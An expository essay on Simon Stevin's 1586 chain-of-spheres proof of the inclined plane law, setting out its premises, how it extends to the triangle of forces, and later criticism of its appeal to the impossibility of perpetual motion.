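# Stevin's chain of spheres and the use of impossibility as a premise

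## The inclined plane before Stevin

An inclined plane is a flat surface with one end higher than the other, such as a ramp. Moving a load up a slope takes less force than lifting it straight up, and a gentler slope takes less force still. The inclined plane law gives the exact force. On a frictionless slope of length L and height h, a body of weight W stays at rest if something pulls it along the slope with a force of W × h/L, or W sin θ, where θ is the angle between the slope and level ground. In 1586 Simon Stevin, an engineer from Bruges, proved the law by imagining a loop of chain hung over two slopes and assuming that the chain cannot set itself moving forever. Physicists have admired the proof ever since, partly because it derives an exact quantity from an odd premise, that something cannot happen. Others have since used the same kind of argument in physics, the theory of rational choice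 and the theory of computation.

Stevin's problem was to find the force that holds a weight still on a slope. Suppose a barrel weighing 100 kilograms sits on a ramp 5 metres long that rises 1 metre, and someone keeps it in place by pulling on a rope that runs along the ramp. By the law of the inclined plane, the pull must equal the weight of 20 kilograms, since 100 × 1/5 = 20. Schoolchildren now learn this as a formula, but in the sixteenth century several able people had other answers, and the few who had the right one did not always know why it was right.

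### Weight, balance and the lever

Stevin defined the heaviness of a body as its power to descend. It acts straight down, which causes most of the difficulty with slopes. A system is in equilibrium when the forces on it balance, so that it does not start to move.

The best understood case of equilibrium was the lever, a beam resting on a pivot. Two weights on opposite sides balance when weight multiplied by distance from the pivot is the same for both. So 6 pounds hung 2 feet to the left will balance 4 pounds hung 3 feet to the right, because 6 × 2 and 4 × 3 both make 12. Archimedes had proved this in the third century BC, and Stevin found a neater proof.

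A uniform bar 10 feet long that weighs 10 pounds balances when hung by its middle, because the two halves are alike. An imaginary cut 6 feet from the left end divides it into two pieces. The left piece weighs 6 pounds and has its centre 2 feet from the middle of the bar, while the right piece weighs 4 pounds and has its centre 3 feet from the middle on the other side. The imaginary cut changes nothing, so the bar still balances, and 6 pounds at 2 feet must balance 4 pounds at 3 feet. The proof's weakness is its assumption that each piece acts as if all its weight hung from its own centre of gravity. E. J. Dijksterhuis, the historian who edited the mechanical volume of *The Principal Works of Simon Stevin* (1955), pointed out that this is far from self-evident. Still, the proof is a good example of how Stevin worked. He took an arrangement that everybody agrees is at rest, divided it differently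 in thought, and derived a ratio.

In the example, a 4-pound weight has the same effect as a 6-pound one because of where it hangs. Stevin coined the word *staltwicht* for the weight that a body has in effect, given its position. The English edition translates it as "apparent weight". He never defined it properly, and Dijksterhuis noted that it sometimes means the turning effect of a weight on a lever and sometimes the part of a force that acts along a line. Koetsier (2010), in *Simon Stevin and the Rise of Archimedean Mechanics in the Renaissance*, preferred the translation "positional weight", since medieval writers on balances already had a similar notion. For a body on a slope, though, the meaning is clear enough. It is the body's pull along the slope, and the problem of the inclined plane is to find how large that pull is.

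All of this assumes a slope without friction. On a real plank, friction also helps hold the barrel. If the slope is gentle, the barrel may stay put with no rope at all. On a steeper slope, a range of pulls will keep it still, from just enough to stop it sliding to almost enough to drag it up. Without friction, only one pull will hold the barrel still, and its size depends only on the barrel's weight and the shape of the slope.

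### Wrong answers and a right one

The law of the lever does not directly give the force needed to hold a weight on a slope. On a lever, both weights pull straight down, and each has a measurable arm. On a slope, the weight pulls down, the rope pulls at an angle, and the plank pushes back in a third direction, supporting part of the load. Sixteenth-century mechanics had no accepted rule for combining forces that point in different directions.

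Common sense gives the force needed to hold a barrel on a slope only at the two extremes. On level ground the barrel needs no pull, and on a vertical wall the rope must bear the whole weight because the plank carries nothing. Many rules fit both cases but differ at the angles in between. In 1570 Girolamo Cardano, an Italian physician and mathematician, proposed one of them, that the force is proportional to the angle of the slope. At 30 degrees, a third of the way from level to vertical, his rule gives a third of the weight, but the correct figure is half. Experience with rough planks and heavy loads would not easily have exposed the error. Koetsier reports that Cardano's is the only wrong treatment of the slope that Stevin criticised.

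An older mistake, also in circulation, came from Pappus of Alexandria, a Greek mathematician of the fourth century. He started with the effort needed to drag a load along level ground and tried to work out how much a slope multiplies it. He pictured the load as a ball touching the slope at one point and treated it as a lever with its pivot directly above that point. Then he calculated what extra weight, placed at the uphill edge of the ball, would keep it from rolling down. This reasoning is sound, but he then wrongly assumed that moving the ball up the slope takes the same effort as dragging the ball and the extra weight together along level ground.

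Pappus's method fails at its last step, which multiplies the effort needed to move the load on level ground. Without friction, that effort is zero, so the method yields a pull of zero on every slope. With friction, a slope of 30 degrees doubles the effort needed on the level, one of 60 degrees multiplies it about seven and a half times, and the effort grows without limit as the slope nears the vertical. Yet holding a load on a vertical rope takes a force equal only to its weight.

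Pappus's solution stayed in circulation because of his authority. Guidobaldo del Monte, a leading Italian writer on mechanics in Stevin's day, did not solve the inclined plane in his textbook, and the Italian translation of 1581 added Pappus's solution. In 1588, two years after Stevin's proof appeared, Guidobaldo published Pappus's *Collection* in Latin. Koetsier doubts that Stevin had read either book, because Stevin never discusses the screw, which both treat as one of the basic machines.

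The correct answer was by then more than three hundred years old. Historians attribute it to the school of Jordanus de Nemore, a thirteenth-century writer on the "science of weights". It concerns two slopes of equal height that meet at a peak, with a weight on each and a cord over the top joining them. The weights balance if they are proportional to the lengths of their slopes. If one weight slid down, the other would have to climb the same distance along its own slope. The heavier weight is on the gentler slope, so its height would change by less, in exactly the proportion in which it weighs more, and neither weight can move the other. When one slope is vertical, the weight on it hangs from the cord, and the rule becomes the inclined plane law.

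The Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia printed the medieval proof in 1546, following the text almost word for word, and a Latin version came out in Venice in 1565. It is unclear whether Stevin knew the proof. In the dedication of his book he declared that the theory of weights acting obliquely had been completely unknown before him, which is false. Koetsier thinks Stevin probably knew the medieval answer, which would have made it natural to divide the load into equal units along each slope, but allows that Stevin may never have seen the result or may not have understood it.

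Stevin would have disliked the proof in any case, because it explains why two weights stay still by describing what would happen if they moved, and he thought this absurd. In an appendix he attacked a similar explanation of the lever, which appealed to the circles that the ends of the beam would trace if it turned. He argued that a thing hanging motionless describes no circle, so the circles cannot be what keeps it still. Dijksterhuis called the criticism severe and rather unjust, since the method Stevin rejected turned out to be very fruitful in later mechanics. The objection is also a little at odds with Stevin's own proof, which supposes for the sake of argument that a chain moves. But it explains why he looked for another proof of a law that was already in print.

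### Stevin and his book

Little is known about Stevin's early life. The inscription on a portrait in Leiden puts his birth in 1548, and legal papers of 1577, which describe him as about twenty-eight, roughly agree. He worked as a bookkeeper and cashier in Antwerp and then in the tax administration of the district around Bruges, and travelled in Poland, Prussia and Norway. He settled in Leiden in 1581 and enrolled at the university there in 1583. From 1584 he took out patents on drainage and dredging machinery, and he built and improved windmills with Johan de Groot, father of the jurist Hugo Grotius. He later taught mathematics and science to Prince Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army in the war against Spain, and served as an army quartermaster until he died in 1620.

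Stevin also wrote on many other subjects, including interest tables, decimal fractions, fortification, book-keeping, musical tuning and the tides. He and De Groot dropped two lead balls of different weights from 30 feet and found that they landed together, some years before the similar trial that, according to legend, took place at the Tower of Pisa.

*De Beghinselen der Weeghconst*, "The Principles of the Art of Weighing", appeared in Leiden in 1586, in one volume with a book on practical machines and another on the pressure of water. By "art" Stevin meant a discipline much like arithmetic or geometry. Van Dyck, in *Causality and the Reduction to Art of Simon Stevin’s Mechanics*, connects the title with a Renaissance ideal, the "reduction to art", in which an author arranged a field of practical work so that a few principles would cover as many cases as possible. Stevin opened with definitions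 and postulates, in the style of Euclid. The first eighteen propositions deal with weights that act vertically, and they rest on the law of the lever. The nineteenth introduces weights that act at an angle, and it contains the chain. Most of the rest of the first part of the book depends on either the law of the lever or the nineteenth proposition.

Stevin wrote the book in Dutch on principle. Scholars used Latin, and he objected that this shut out capable people who had never studied it. He also held that Dutch was the best language for science because it had many one-syllable words that combined easily into new ones, and he counted words in Dutch, Latin and Greek to prove it. Few people outside the Low Countries could read the book until Willebrord Snellius translated it into Latin in 1608.

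The title page shows a picture of the chain, fourteen balls on a string draped over a triangle, surrounded by the motto *Wonder en is gheen wonder*. The "en" is part of an old Dutch double negative, not the English "and", so the motto means "A wonder is no wonder" or, in Koetsier's version, "The miracle is no miracle". Three centuries later, the physicist Ernst Mach treated the motto as significant.

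Stevin put his emblem, the chain of spheres, on some of his publications but not all. According to the bibliography that Dijksterhuis compiled, it is on the title pages of all three treatises of 1586, on the collected *Wisconstighe Ghedachtenissen* ("Mathematical Memoirs") of 1608 and their Latin translation, and on the *Materiae Politicae*, a volume of papers that his son Hendrick published some thirty years after his death. *De Thiende*, his 1585 pamphlet on decimals, has the printer's mark, a hand holding a pair of compasses, and the French translation of the memoirs has an angel with a book and a scythe. Stevin also put the emblem on one of his inventions, a mechanical roasting spit. Linda Hall Library's *Simon Stevin* (2022) mentions two later uses: a bronze statue of Stevin in Bruges points to a drawing of the chain, and the editors of the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography* stamped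 the emblem on the covers of all sixteen volumes.

If the chain ran, it would be a perpetual motion machine. Around 1586 this meant a device that would keep moving for ever without wind, water, muscle or anything else outside to drive it. Many people hoped to build one by arranging weights on a wheel or chain so that their own heaviness kept it turning. Stevin called such motion *eeuwich roersel*, "eternal motion". In *Prelude to the Epoch of Galileo* (1858), William Whewell imagined somebody asking Stevin why a loop of chain hung over a triangular beam should not go round and round by its own weight.

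## Stevin's proof, step by step

Stevin took it for granted that the chain stays still, and from this he worked out how hard each sphere pulls along its slope. The argument is Proposition XIX of his book and fills little more than a page.

### The fourteen spheres

Stevin's proof uses a triangle standing upright on a level base AC, with its peak at B. The left side, AB, is twice as long as the right side, BC, so it slopes more gently. Two spheres of equal weight lie on the triangle, one on each side. Stevin wanted to prove that the sphere on the short side has twice the apparent weight of the sphere on the long side. The general theorem is that equal bodies have apparent weights in inverse proportion to the lengths of their slopes.

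Stevin could compare apparent weights without measuring them. As Van Dyck explains, Stevin coined a second word, *evenstaltwichtigh*, for two bodies that keep each other in equilibrium, even if one is heavier. So two loads on two slopes have equal apparent weight if neither moves the other when a string joins them over the peak.

Stevin added twelve more spheres to make a wreath of fourteen, all of the same size and weight and evenly spaced on a string through their centres. Four lie on AB and two on BC, in proportion to the lengths of the sides, and the other eight hang in a loop below the base. The spheres can turn on the string, and the string can slide over three fixed points. If somebody pulls one side of the wreath down, the spheres roll along the slopes.

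Suppose that the four spheres on AB have a greater apparent weight than the two on BC. The hanging loop adds four spheres to each side, making eight on the left and six on the right, so the left side is still heavier. Stevin wrote that what is heavier always outweighs what is lighter, so the eight roll down and the six rise. He followed the motion until the top sphere on AB had reached the place of the nearest hanging sphere. Every sphere had then moved four places, though one would have been enough for the proof. There are still four spheres on AB and two on BC, and because all the spheres are alike, the wreath looks just as it did at the start. The left side therefore outweighs the right again, and the wreath keeps moving forever.

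In *Beghinselen der weeghconst*, Stevin wrote that the spheres would then make an eternal motion *uyt haer seluen*, "of themselves", and called this *valsch*, "false" ("absurd" in the English edition). Since the supposition leads to something false, the wreath does not start to move, and its two sides must have equal apparent weight. Stevin argued only the case in which the four spheres outweigh the two, but the same reasoning would apply if the two outweighed the four, with the wreath turning the other way.

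Stevin then removed the hanging spheres, four from each side, leaving four spheres on AB with the same apparent weight as two on BC. Each sphere on BC therefore has twice the apparent weight of each sphere on AB, as he had set out to prove.

This last step needs care because, as Dijksterhuis noted, removing equal weights from two balanced sides does not always leave them balanced. If Stevin had removed one sphere from each slope, for instance, the three left on AB would have pulled up the one left on BC, since one sphere on BC balances only two on AB. Removing the hanging spheres does keep the balance, because the four on the left hang exactly as the four on the right do.

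### The premises

Stevin did not number his assumptions, and he left some of them unstated. Written out, the proof has six premises and a conclusion.

P1. The spheres are identical and evenly spaced, so the number on each slope is proportional to the slope's length. Spheres on the same slope have equal apparent weights, so the total apparent weight on a slope is that of one sphere times the number of spheres.

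P2. If one side of the wreath has a greater apparent weight than the other, that side sinks and the wreath starts to move.

P3. Moving the wreath round by one place, or by any whole number of places, restores the original arrangement.

P4. The same arrangement always has the same effect, so a wreath that starts to move will go on moving for ever.

P5. A wreath cannot, of itself, start to move and go on for ever.

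P6. The hanging spheres pull equally on both sides, so taking them away does not disturb the balance between the slopes.

Stevin concludes that the spheres on one slope together have the same apparent weight as those on the other. The apparent weight of a single sphere is therefore inversely proportional to the length of its slope.

P2, P3 and P4 imply that a wreath with unequal sides would move for ever. P5 rules this out, so the sides are equal. P6 extends the equality from the whole wreath to the spheres on the slopes, and P1 turns it into a ratio. P2 holds only without friction, since a slightly heavier side might stay still on a rough slope.

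### From a ratio to W sin θ

Stevin's theorem compares two slopes, whereas the modern law gives the pull on a single slope as a fraction of the weight. The modern law follows from Stevin's theorem when one of the two slopes is vertical, because a sphere on a vertical side hangs freely and pulls with its whole weight W. MathPages' *Wonder En Is Gheen Wonder* derives the law this way.

Let the slope have length L and height h, and let the spheres be a distance d apart. There are then L/d spheres on the slope and h/d on the vertical side. If each sphere on the slope pulls along it with a force F, the two sides balance when

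(L/d) × F = (h/d) × W.

The spacing d cancels, which leaves

F = W × h/L = W sin θ.

If a slope is 5 feet long and rises 3 feet, and the spheres are spaced a foot apart, five spheres lie on the slope and three hang beside the vertical side. If each weighs 10 pounds, the three hanging spheres pull with 30 pounds. The five on the slope must also pull with 30 pounds between them, which is 6 pounds each, or 10 × 3/5. The fraction 3/5 is the sine of the slope's angle with the ground, which is about 37 degrees. On a slope 10 feet long with the same rise, ten spheres would share the 30 pounds, and each would pull with 3 pounds.

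Stevin never gave the height of his triangle, and he did not need it. If BC is vertical, AB makes an angle of 30 degrees with the ground, and a sphere on BC pulls with its whole weight while a sphere on AB pulls with half its weight. If BC slopes at 60 degrees, AB slopes at about 26 degrees, and the pulls are 87 and 43 per cent of the weight. Both pulls depend on the height, but the pull on BC is always twice the pull on AB.

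A uniform chain makes it easier to see why the sides balance. The tension at any point of a chain is the force with which the parts on either side pull on each other. Suppose the chain weighs w pounds per foot and lies on a slope of height h and length L. A short piece of length s weighs w × s, and by the inclined plane law it pulls along the slope with w × s × h/L. Since s × h/L is the height the piece climbs, each piece adds w times its own rise to the tension. All the pieces from the foot of the slope to the peak therefore add w × h, which depends on the height of the slope but not on its length.

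With a chain of 2 pounds per foot, the 5-foot slope carries 10 pounds of chain, which pulls along the slope with a force of 6 pounds. The vertical side carries 3 feet of chain, which pulls with its full weight of 6 pounds. If the slope were 100 feet long and still rose 3 feet, it would carry 200 pounds of chain and the pull would still be 6 pounds. In the hanging loop too, the change in tension depends only on the change in height. Its two ends are level, so the tension is the same at both, and it rises by 6 pounds from each end to the peak. The two pulls at the peak are therefore equal, whatever the shape of the triangle. Since this calculation uses the inclined plane law, it can check Stevin's result but cannot serve as a second proof.

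### Slopes that the spheres do not fit

Stevin's proof uses only one ratio, 2 to 1, and his own standard for proofs was stricter than that. In an appendix to the book, he distinguished a mathematical proof, which covers all cases and shows the cause, from a practical proof, which covers only the case in hand. His example of a practical proof is a man who takes a right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 feet and finds that 9 and 16 make 25, but learns nothing about other triangles. Stevin added that numbers do no harm in a proof if they only express the ratios between the parts of a figure, because the proof then covers every figure with those ratios. By this standard, the proof with fourteen spheres establishes the law for every triangle with one side twice as long as the other, whatever its height.

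Other whole-number ratios need only a different number of spheres, such as the five and three above. But many slopes have no such ratio. On a slope of 45 degrees, the length is √2 times the height, and no two whole numbers have exactly that ratio, so no number of spheres, however closely packed, will fit both the slope and the vertical side exactly. An ideal chain with no gaps would fit any slope, since its weight on each side is proportional to the length, but real matter comes in separate pieces.

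In *Newton's Second Law*, Nordmann (2026) closes the gap in two steps. He first proves that a body never pulls less on a steeper slope than on a gentler one. Suppose two equal bodies are joined by a string over a peak, one on a slope of 30 degrees and the other on a slope of 60. If the body on the steeper slope pulled less, the other would slide down and drag it up. For every metre the string moved, the first body would sink 50 centimetres and the second would rise 87. Overall, the pair would have raised weight with no outside help, which a broader version of P5 forbids.

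The other step is to trap the unknown pull between two known ones. The sine of 45 degrees is 0.7071 and so on without end. A slope that rises 7 feet in 10 is slightly gentler than 45 degrees, and one that rises 8 feet in 10 is steeper. Spheres a foot apart fit both of these, and the pulls on them are 0.7W and 0.8W. The pull at 45 degrees therefore lies between 0.7W and 0.8W. With a hundred spheres on the slope, the limits narrow to 0.70W and 0.71W, and with a thousand to 0.707W and 0.708W. In general, with n spheres on the slope, there is a whole number k such that

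k/n ≤ sin θ < (k + 1)/n,

and the pull lies between (k/n) × W and ((k + 1)/n) × W. The gap between the limits is W/n, which is as small as anyone likes if n is large enough. The only value that lies between the limits for every n is W sin θ.

### From spheres to ropes

In the twelve corollaries that follow the proposition, Stevin turned a theorem about spheres into a method for finding forces. He first replaced the four spheres on AB with a single sphere and the two on BC with a sphere half as heavy, and joined them by a string over the peak. The weights are still in the ratio 4 to 2, so they balance. This is the medieval rule of the school of Jordanus, that weights balance when they are proportional to the lengths of their slopes.

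Next he made BC vertical, put a pulley at the peak, and replaced the sphere on that side with a hanging weight of any shape. This weight measures the pull needed to hold a load on the slope with a rope parallel to it. If the slope is twice as long as it is high, a load of 100 pounds needs a counterweight of 50 pounds.

Stevin then replaced the sphere on the slope with a prism, a long block that stands at right angles to the slope and touches it at one point. From the centre of the block he drew two lines to its uphill side, one straight up and the other along the rope. These lines and the part of the side between them form a right-angled triangle with the same shape as the slope. The ratio of the vertical line to the line along the rope equals the ratio of the slope's length to its height, and therefore the ratio of the block's weight to the pull. So one can find the pull by drawing the triangle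 to scale and measuring these two lines.

Suppose a 50-pound block rests on the slope that rises 3 feet for every 5 feet along its surface. If the upright line is 5 inches long, the line along the rope is 3 inches long, and the pull is 30 pounds. The third side of the triangle, 4 inches long and at right angles to the slope, represents the 40-pound force with which the slope pushes on the block. Stevin did not mention this push here. He compared only the weight that would hold up the block by lifting it vertically and the weight that would hold it by pulling along the slope.

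MathPages finds the slope's push on the body by swapping the roles of the string and the slope. A second frictionless surface, at right angles to the string, replaces the string and holds the body in place. The first slope's push then acts like a rope pulling the body along the second surface. That surface makes an angle of 90° − θ with the ground, so the push is W sin(90° − θ), or W cos θ. For the 50-pound block, that is again 40 pounds.

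### Pulling at an angle

In the sixth corollary, Stevin let the rope pull in a direction that was not parallel to the slope. He drew a line from the centre of the block along the rope's new direction until it met the side of the block, extending that side if necessary. The length of this line divided by the length of the upright line again gives the pull as a fraction of the weight.

If a horizontal rope holds the 50-pound block, the line along the rope is 3¾ inches long on the same scale as before, so the pull is 37½ pounds. This is more than the 30 pounds that suffice along the slope, because a horizontal rope also presses the block against the slope, which raises the slope's push from 40 pounds to 62½. If φ is the angle between the rope and the slope, the pull is W sin θ / cos φ, which is smallest when φ is zero. Later in his book, in the twenty-fourth proposition, Stevin gives a matching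 result for a block that can turn about a fixed point on its axis. A given pull at a given place has the greatest effect when it acts at right angles to the axis.

The rule is now called the triangle of forces. Three forces that act at one point balance if lines drawn in their directions, with lengths proportional to their sizes, join up to form a triangle. Whewell, in *History of Mechanics*, credited Stevin with stating it distinctly, which is a little generous because Stevin's proof covers only a pull at right angles to the slope's push. Dijksterhuis pointed out that for other directions, the argument of the sixth corollary instead gives the weight of a second body on a different slope, tied to the block by a string that runs parallel first to one slope and then to the other. It is unclear how this applies to a rope that pulls the block itself at an angle, although Stevin's answer is correct.

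What Stevin had already proved is enough to close the gap. In the right-angled case, a force can be split into one part along the slope and another at right angles to it, and the force in the rope can be split the same way. The part at right angles only changes how hard the block presses on the slope, so the part along the slope must supply the whole 30 pounds. This gives the triangle for any direction of pull.

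Once he had the triangle, Stevin could remove the slope and rest the block on a peg where the two had touched, and the same proportion held. Van Dyck describes how the slope disappears as a physical object in this way, leaving only a triangle of ratios. In the remaining corollaries, Stevin attached the rope at other points and considered blocks that lean in other directions or lie level. Here too the proofs are weaker than the results, and Dijksterhuis found one of the proofs far from convincing.

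These corollaries lead to Proposition XX, a rule for any prism that turns about a fixed point and is held by a rope at another point of its axis. Stevin drew a vertical line from the second point to the side of the prism, and another line along the rope. The vertical lift needed to hold the prism is to the pull needed along the rope as the first line is to the second. In his example, a prism weighing 6 pounds needs a vertical lift of 4 pounds. The line along the rope is half as long as the vertical one, so a pull of 2 pounds along the rope is enough. Further on, he calculated how much of a load each of two slanting ropes carries, and extended the rules from prisms to bodies of any shape.

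Stevin also wanted people to see that the proportions were true. In the companion book on practical machines, he described an instrument for weighing slanting pulls, which he called an oblique balance. He warned that moving machines always meet resistance that no builder can remove. The calculated force would therefore just hold the load, and a worker who wants to lift it must pull harder, by an amount that the theory does not give.

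Stevin concluded from the sixth corollary that any weight, however small, will pull a load along a level surface, however heavy the load is. As a slope becomes gentler, the line along the rope shrinks compared with the upright line. When the ground is level, the line along the rope has no length, so the upright line has no ratio to it, and no pulling weight can be in equilibrium with the load. Stevin added "mathematically speaking", and then applied the result to ships on water and wagons on level land. Moving them does not take even "the force of a fly" beyond what is needed to overcome the water, the air, and the rubbing of axles and wheels.

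Pappus's method fails because this force is zero. Stevin's claim is correct, but a small force accelerates a heavy load slowly. Without friction or air resistance, a force equal to the weight of one kilogram would move a ten-tonne wagon less than two metres in the first minute.

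## Testing the premises: which perpetual motion is excluded?

Stevin's conclusion follows from his six premises, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt one of them. Critics usually doubt P5, that a wreath cannot start to move by itself and go on for ever. In a footnote to his edition, Dijksterhuis agreed that perpetual motion is impossible in the real world, but wrote that this is no good reason to call it absurd in the ideal world of Stevin's proof, which has no friction or air. The other premises have weak points too, but most are easier to fix.

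### A slope without friction

P1, the premise that equal spheres on the same slope pull equally hard wherever they lie, is strictly false. Weight acts towards the centre of the Earth, so the verticals at the two ends of a plank are not quite parallel, and the plank is very slightly steeper at one end than at the other. As Van Dyck points out, Stevin saw that if verticals converge, only a perfect sphere has an exact centre of gravity, and he ignored the problem because his instruments were tiny compared with the Earth. On a plank 5 metres long, the two verticals differ by less than a fifth of a second of arc, too little for any workshop balance to detect.

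P2, that the side with the greater apparent weight sinks, fails on any real slope if the difference is small. In the earlier example, the chain weighs 2 pounds per foot, with 10 pounds of it on a slope 5 feet long and 6 pounds hanging down the vertical side, which is 3 feet high. The slope pushes on the chain with a force of 8 pounds. If friction can resist a pull of up to three tenths of that force, which is typical for metal on wood, it can hold back a difference of 2.4 pounds.

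If Cardano was right that the pull is proportional to the angle, the chain on the slope would pull with 4.1 pounds instead of 6, and the vertical side would have a surplus of 1.9 pounds. Friction could still keep the chain from moving, so seeing a real chain stay at rest on a real block does not show whether Cardano's rule or the modern law is correct.

Stevin avoided this by imagining the friction away. Van Dyck (2018), in *Idealization and Galileo's Proto-Inertial Principle*, explains why Stevin thought this was justified. A craftsman can build a balance that stays at rest in almost any position, and with more care he can build a better one. Real balances therefore approach the ideal one, and it seems fair to say the same of smooth slopes. P2 is then true only of an ideal chain, and P5 has to be true of that same chain.

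### Between one place and the next

P3 is that moving the wreath round by one place restores the original arrangement. This is true, but the wreath has to pass through all the positions in between, where the arrangement is different.

The slopes cause little trouble, because each side of Stevin's triangle is a whole number of spacings long, so one sphere joins a slope at its foot just as another leaves it at the peak. The hanging part is less regular. For example, suppose a light string sags between two pegs a foot apart, with 2 feet of string between them and a sphere at every foot. When a sphere is passing over each peg, one sphere hangs in the middle, about 10.4 inches below the pegs. If the string moves along by half a foot, two spheres hang 6 inches below the pegs, one under each. Their combined drop is 12 inches instead of 10.4, so the string would tend to settle there if left alone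 on smooth pegs.

A wreath of separate spheres may therefore have preferred resting positions. If its sides were only slightly out of balance, it might roll less than the distance from one sphere to the next and stop, so there would be no eternal motion and no absurdity. Stevin wrote that the motion would continue because the cause is always the same, but with separate spheres the cause is certain to be the same only each time the wreath has moved by that full distance.

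In 1894 Mach, in *On the Principle of the Conservation of Energy*, suggested replacing the spheres with a heavy, uniform and perfectly flexible cord. Any movement of the cord leaves the arrangement exactly as it was, so the pull on it never varies and it cannot move a little way and settle. Many small spheres have nearly the same effect, because the unevenness is never much more than the pull of a single sphere, which is a very small part of the whole when there are a thousand.

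P4 is that the same arrangement always has the same effect. A wreath that has come round once is not in quite the same state as at the start, because it is now moving. But the pull depends on how the weight lies, which has not changed, so an unbalanced wreath that could start from rest will certainly continue when it is already running. In modern mechanics it will also speed up.

### Three things called perpetual motion

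In modern mechanics, a wheel spinning in a vacuum on frictionless bearings would turn forever with nothing driving it. It could not do useful work, though, because anything it turned would slow it down. *Self-oscillation* (2011), a physics paper, mentions that some people call such a device a perpetual motion machine "of the third kind", although most keep the name for machines that can do a job such as lifting a weight.

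People also use the term for a motion that starts by itself and never settles. The definition needs care, because a frictionless pendulum drawn aside and released does this too, without breaking any law of mechanics. But the pendulum has no speed each time it returns to the point of release. Stevin's unbalanced wreath would still be moving when it returned to its starting arrangement. In modern mechanics, a system that starts from rest with nothing outside to drive it cannot do this.

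Most inventors wanted a cycle that yields work without any input of energy. Their weighted wheels are called overbalanced because one half was supposed to stay heavier than the other. Early examples come from the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II in the twelfth century and the French draftsman Villard de Honnecourt in the thirteenth. A wreath with one heavier side would be such a wheel. It could drive a pump and raise water day after day, although every part of it would keep returning to its starting height. This kind of perpetual motion is also impossible.

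The three are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes Stevin's proof look worse than it is. If the slopes are rough, an unbalanced chain may stay at rest, so we cannot infer from its rest that the pulls are equal. If they are perfectly smooth, a chain may move for ever without breaking any law, so it is unclear why Stevin calls its motion absurd. He seems to need smooth slopes to show that the heavier side sinks and rough ones to show that the motion cannot last.

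### Counting the work in one circuit

Mach resolved the dilemma by changing what the proof excludes. He could easily imagine the cord moving steadily forever if nothing hindered it. But he refused to accept a cord that kept speeding up, or one that kept a steady speed against resistance.

On smooth slopes an unbalanced chain would do the former. Suppose again that Cardano's rule is true, and that 6 feet of chain hang below the triangle. The whole chain is then 14 feet long and weighs 28 pounds. The vertical side has a surplus pull of 1.9 pounds, which stays the same as the links move because the chain is uniform. Over one 14-foot circuit, the surplus does 1.9 × 14, or about 27 foot-pounds of work. Without friction, all of this work goes into speeding up the chain. Starting from rest, the chain would be moving at nearly 8 feet per second after one circuit, 16 after four and 78 after a hundred.

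The same count works for any surplus. If the surplus pull is F, the length of the chain C and its mass M, its speed v after n circuits satisfies

½Mv² = n × F × C.

The right-hand side grows with every circuit unless F is zero. So if a chain cannot gain speed without limit from its own weight, its two sides must pull equally. The argument does not depend on friction or on a ban on endless motion. A balanced chain given a push could circulate for ever at a steady speed and remain balanced.

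Mach's other case, steady motion against resistance, has the same result. If the unbalanced chain were connected to a small winch that held it back with exactly 1.9 pounds, the chain would stop speeding up, and the winch would receive 27 foot-pounds in every circuit. In both cases the chain returns to its starting arrangement and has produced work without any being supplied. Mach thought his changes did not in the least affect the historical value of Stevin's idea.

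### What Stevin thought was absurd

Stevin may not have needed much correction. Van Dyck says commentators have too often ignored the words "of themselves" in the proof. Stevin excluded a motion that begins spontaneously. A chain that starts from rest has to speed up, so on a smooth slope this motion is close to the one Mach excluded. Nordmann's modern version of the proof also uses the premise to rule out spontaneous motion of the necklace in either direction.

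Van Dyck also offers an explanation, based on the centre of gravity, of why Stevin found such a motion absurd. For Stevin this was the point from which a body could hang at rest in any position. A body hung from another point turns until it reaches a preferred position and stays there. Stevin suggested that doubtful readers try this with a wooden ruler with holes in it and a needle as a pivot. On Van Dyck's reading, the wreath is a heavy body made of smaller ones. If its weight could set it moving but never bring it to a position of rest, it would be unlike every other heavy body.

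Whewell had given much the same answer on Stevin's behalf in 1858. If the chain's weight made it move at all, he wrote, it would move towards some particular position and have no tendency to go further once it got there. This can be turned into a short proof:

A chain hung over a smooth triangle would stay at rest in at least one position. All positions of a uniform chain are alike, so it would stay at rest in every position.

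This version does not involve eternal motion, so it doesn't matter whether such motion is absurd. It also handles the frictionless pendulum, which never comes to rest but would stay at the bottom of its swing if placed there at rest.

Evangelista Torricelli, a follower of Galileo, later turned a similar idea into the general principle that two joined weights cannot move by themselves unless their common centre of gravity descends. *Teaching physics during the 17th century* (2013) describes how he applied it to weights on two slopes of equal height. His argument restates the medieval one. If 10 pounds on the slope rise 0.6 feet while 6 pounds on the vertical side sink 1 foot, their common centre of gravity stays at the same height, so neither weight can start to move. The centre of gravity of a uniform chain also stays in the same place as the chain goes round.

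It is not certain that Stevin reasoned like this. He does not mention the centre of gravity of the wreath in the proof, and his definition of the term fits a solid body better than a flexible chain. But Van Dyck's reading agrees with the rest of the book, which bases almost everything about weights that act vertically on the centre of gravity. It also explains the words "of themselves", which would be unnecessary if Stevin had meant only that nothing moves for ever.

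### Motion and its impediments

Stevin's view of friction gave him another reason to reject a wreath that ran for ever. In the preface to his book on practical machines, he called impediments inseparable from everything that moves. His example was a wagon on a hill, whose axles rub against their bearings, its wheels against the road and its body against the air. He gave no rule for the extra force needed to overcome impediments, because he could find no fixed proportion between them and the moving bodies. In an appendix, he described dropping a single hair of cotton and a tightly tied one-pound packet of the same cotton from 5 or 6 feet. The hair took at least twenty-five times as long to land.

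Van Dyck (2017), in *Motion and proportion in Simon Stevin's mechanics*, argues that Stevin therefore allowed himself to idealise rest but not motion, and treats this difference as essential to understanding the proof. Friction may help to keep a real balance still, but one can understand why it is in equilibrium without mentioning friction. A moving body without impediments, however, would have made no sense to Stevin, because he considered impediments an inseparable attribute of moving bodies, which he defined as one that cannot be taken away from a thing without destroying it. His reason was that he knew of no instrument that showed motion in its pure form, as a good balance shows equilibrium. He did not think that all motion must have a medium, since he believed that a vacuum was possible.

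If all motion meets resistance, a wreath that ran for ever would have to keep overcoming resistance with nothing to supply the effort. Stevin's P5 would then exclude the same steady motion against resistance that Mach excluded, and Dijksterhuis's frictionless chain would be outside its scope. A critic can still object that Stevin ignores friction when deciding whether the wreath starts but assumes it when deciding whether the wreath can continue.

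One can answer the critic without assuming a perfectly smooth slope. With Cardano's surplus of 1.9 pounds, the rough chain stayed still because friction could resist 2.4 pounds. If we polish the slope until friction can resist only 0.8 pounds, the chain will start moving and keep going round against friction for ever. Since this is impossible, the surplus cannot be 1.9 pounds. If friction can be made as small as we like, the same argument rules out every other surplus, so the surplus must be zero.

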